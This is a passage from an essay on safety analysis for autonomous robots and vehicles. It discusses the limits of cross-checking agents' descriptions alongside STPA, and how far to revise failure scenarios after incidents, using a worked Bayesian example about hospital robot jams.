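The checks wouldn't detect a false belief that all the agents shared. If every agent believed that the footbridge was closed, their descriptions would agree. Designers also have to decide what the safe mode should do, since stopping was meant to be the cautious action in Wuhan. Somebody still has to write the list of situations, so the checks depend on the kind of advance analysis that Harel criticises. Harel acknowledges that success depends on the quality of the descriptions, that keeping them synchronised can cause delays, and that the proposal still needs formal definition and testing. For now, the proposal is a reason to add monitoring to STPA, not to replace STPA.

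### Learning too much from the latest incident

Frequent revision is also risky because analysts may rewrite a scenario to match whatever went wrong last. After the San Francisco power cut, a revision about dark traffic lights would have missed the fireworks traffic and the floods that later stranded Waymo's cars. If analysts had instead revised the scenario to cover many cars getting stuck at once, they would at least have been prompted to consider other causes.

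Analysts shouldn't ignore incidents, which often contain more information than quiet periods. Suppose the hospital thinks its barriers are equally likely to be independent or to share a weakness. If jams occur at random at the estimated rates, the chance of a year without one is 94 percent if the barriers are independent and 60 percent if they share a weakness. A quiet year should raise the hospital's confidence in independence only from 50 to 61 percent, while a year with at least one jam should raise the probability of a shared weakness from 50 to 87 percent.

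This holds only if the jam happened the way the scenario describes. If a robot's battery failed in the lobby, the jam gives little evidence about whether the barriers share a weakness. The analysts should add a path that starts with a battery failure and keep the one about false reports.

Before revising a scenario after an incident, analysts can write down which recorded assumption the incident contradicts. If it contradicts none and reveals no new failure path, the scenario can stay as it is. Analysts should also keep each old version with its date and the reason for the change. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the scenario until it seemed to have predicted everything, and nobody could tell whether the earlier versions had been any good.
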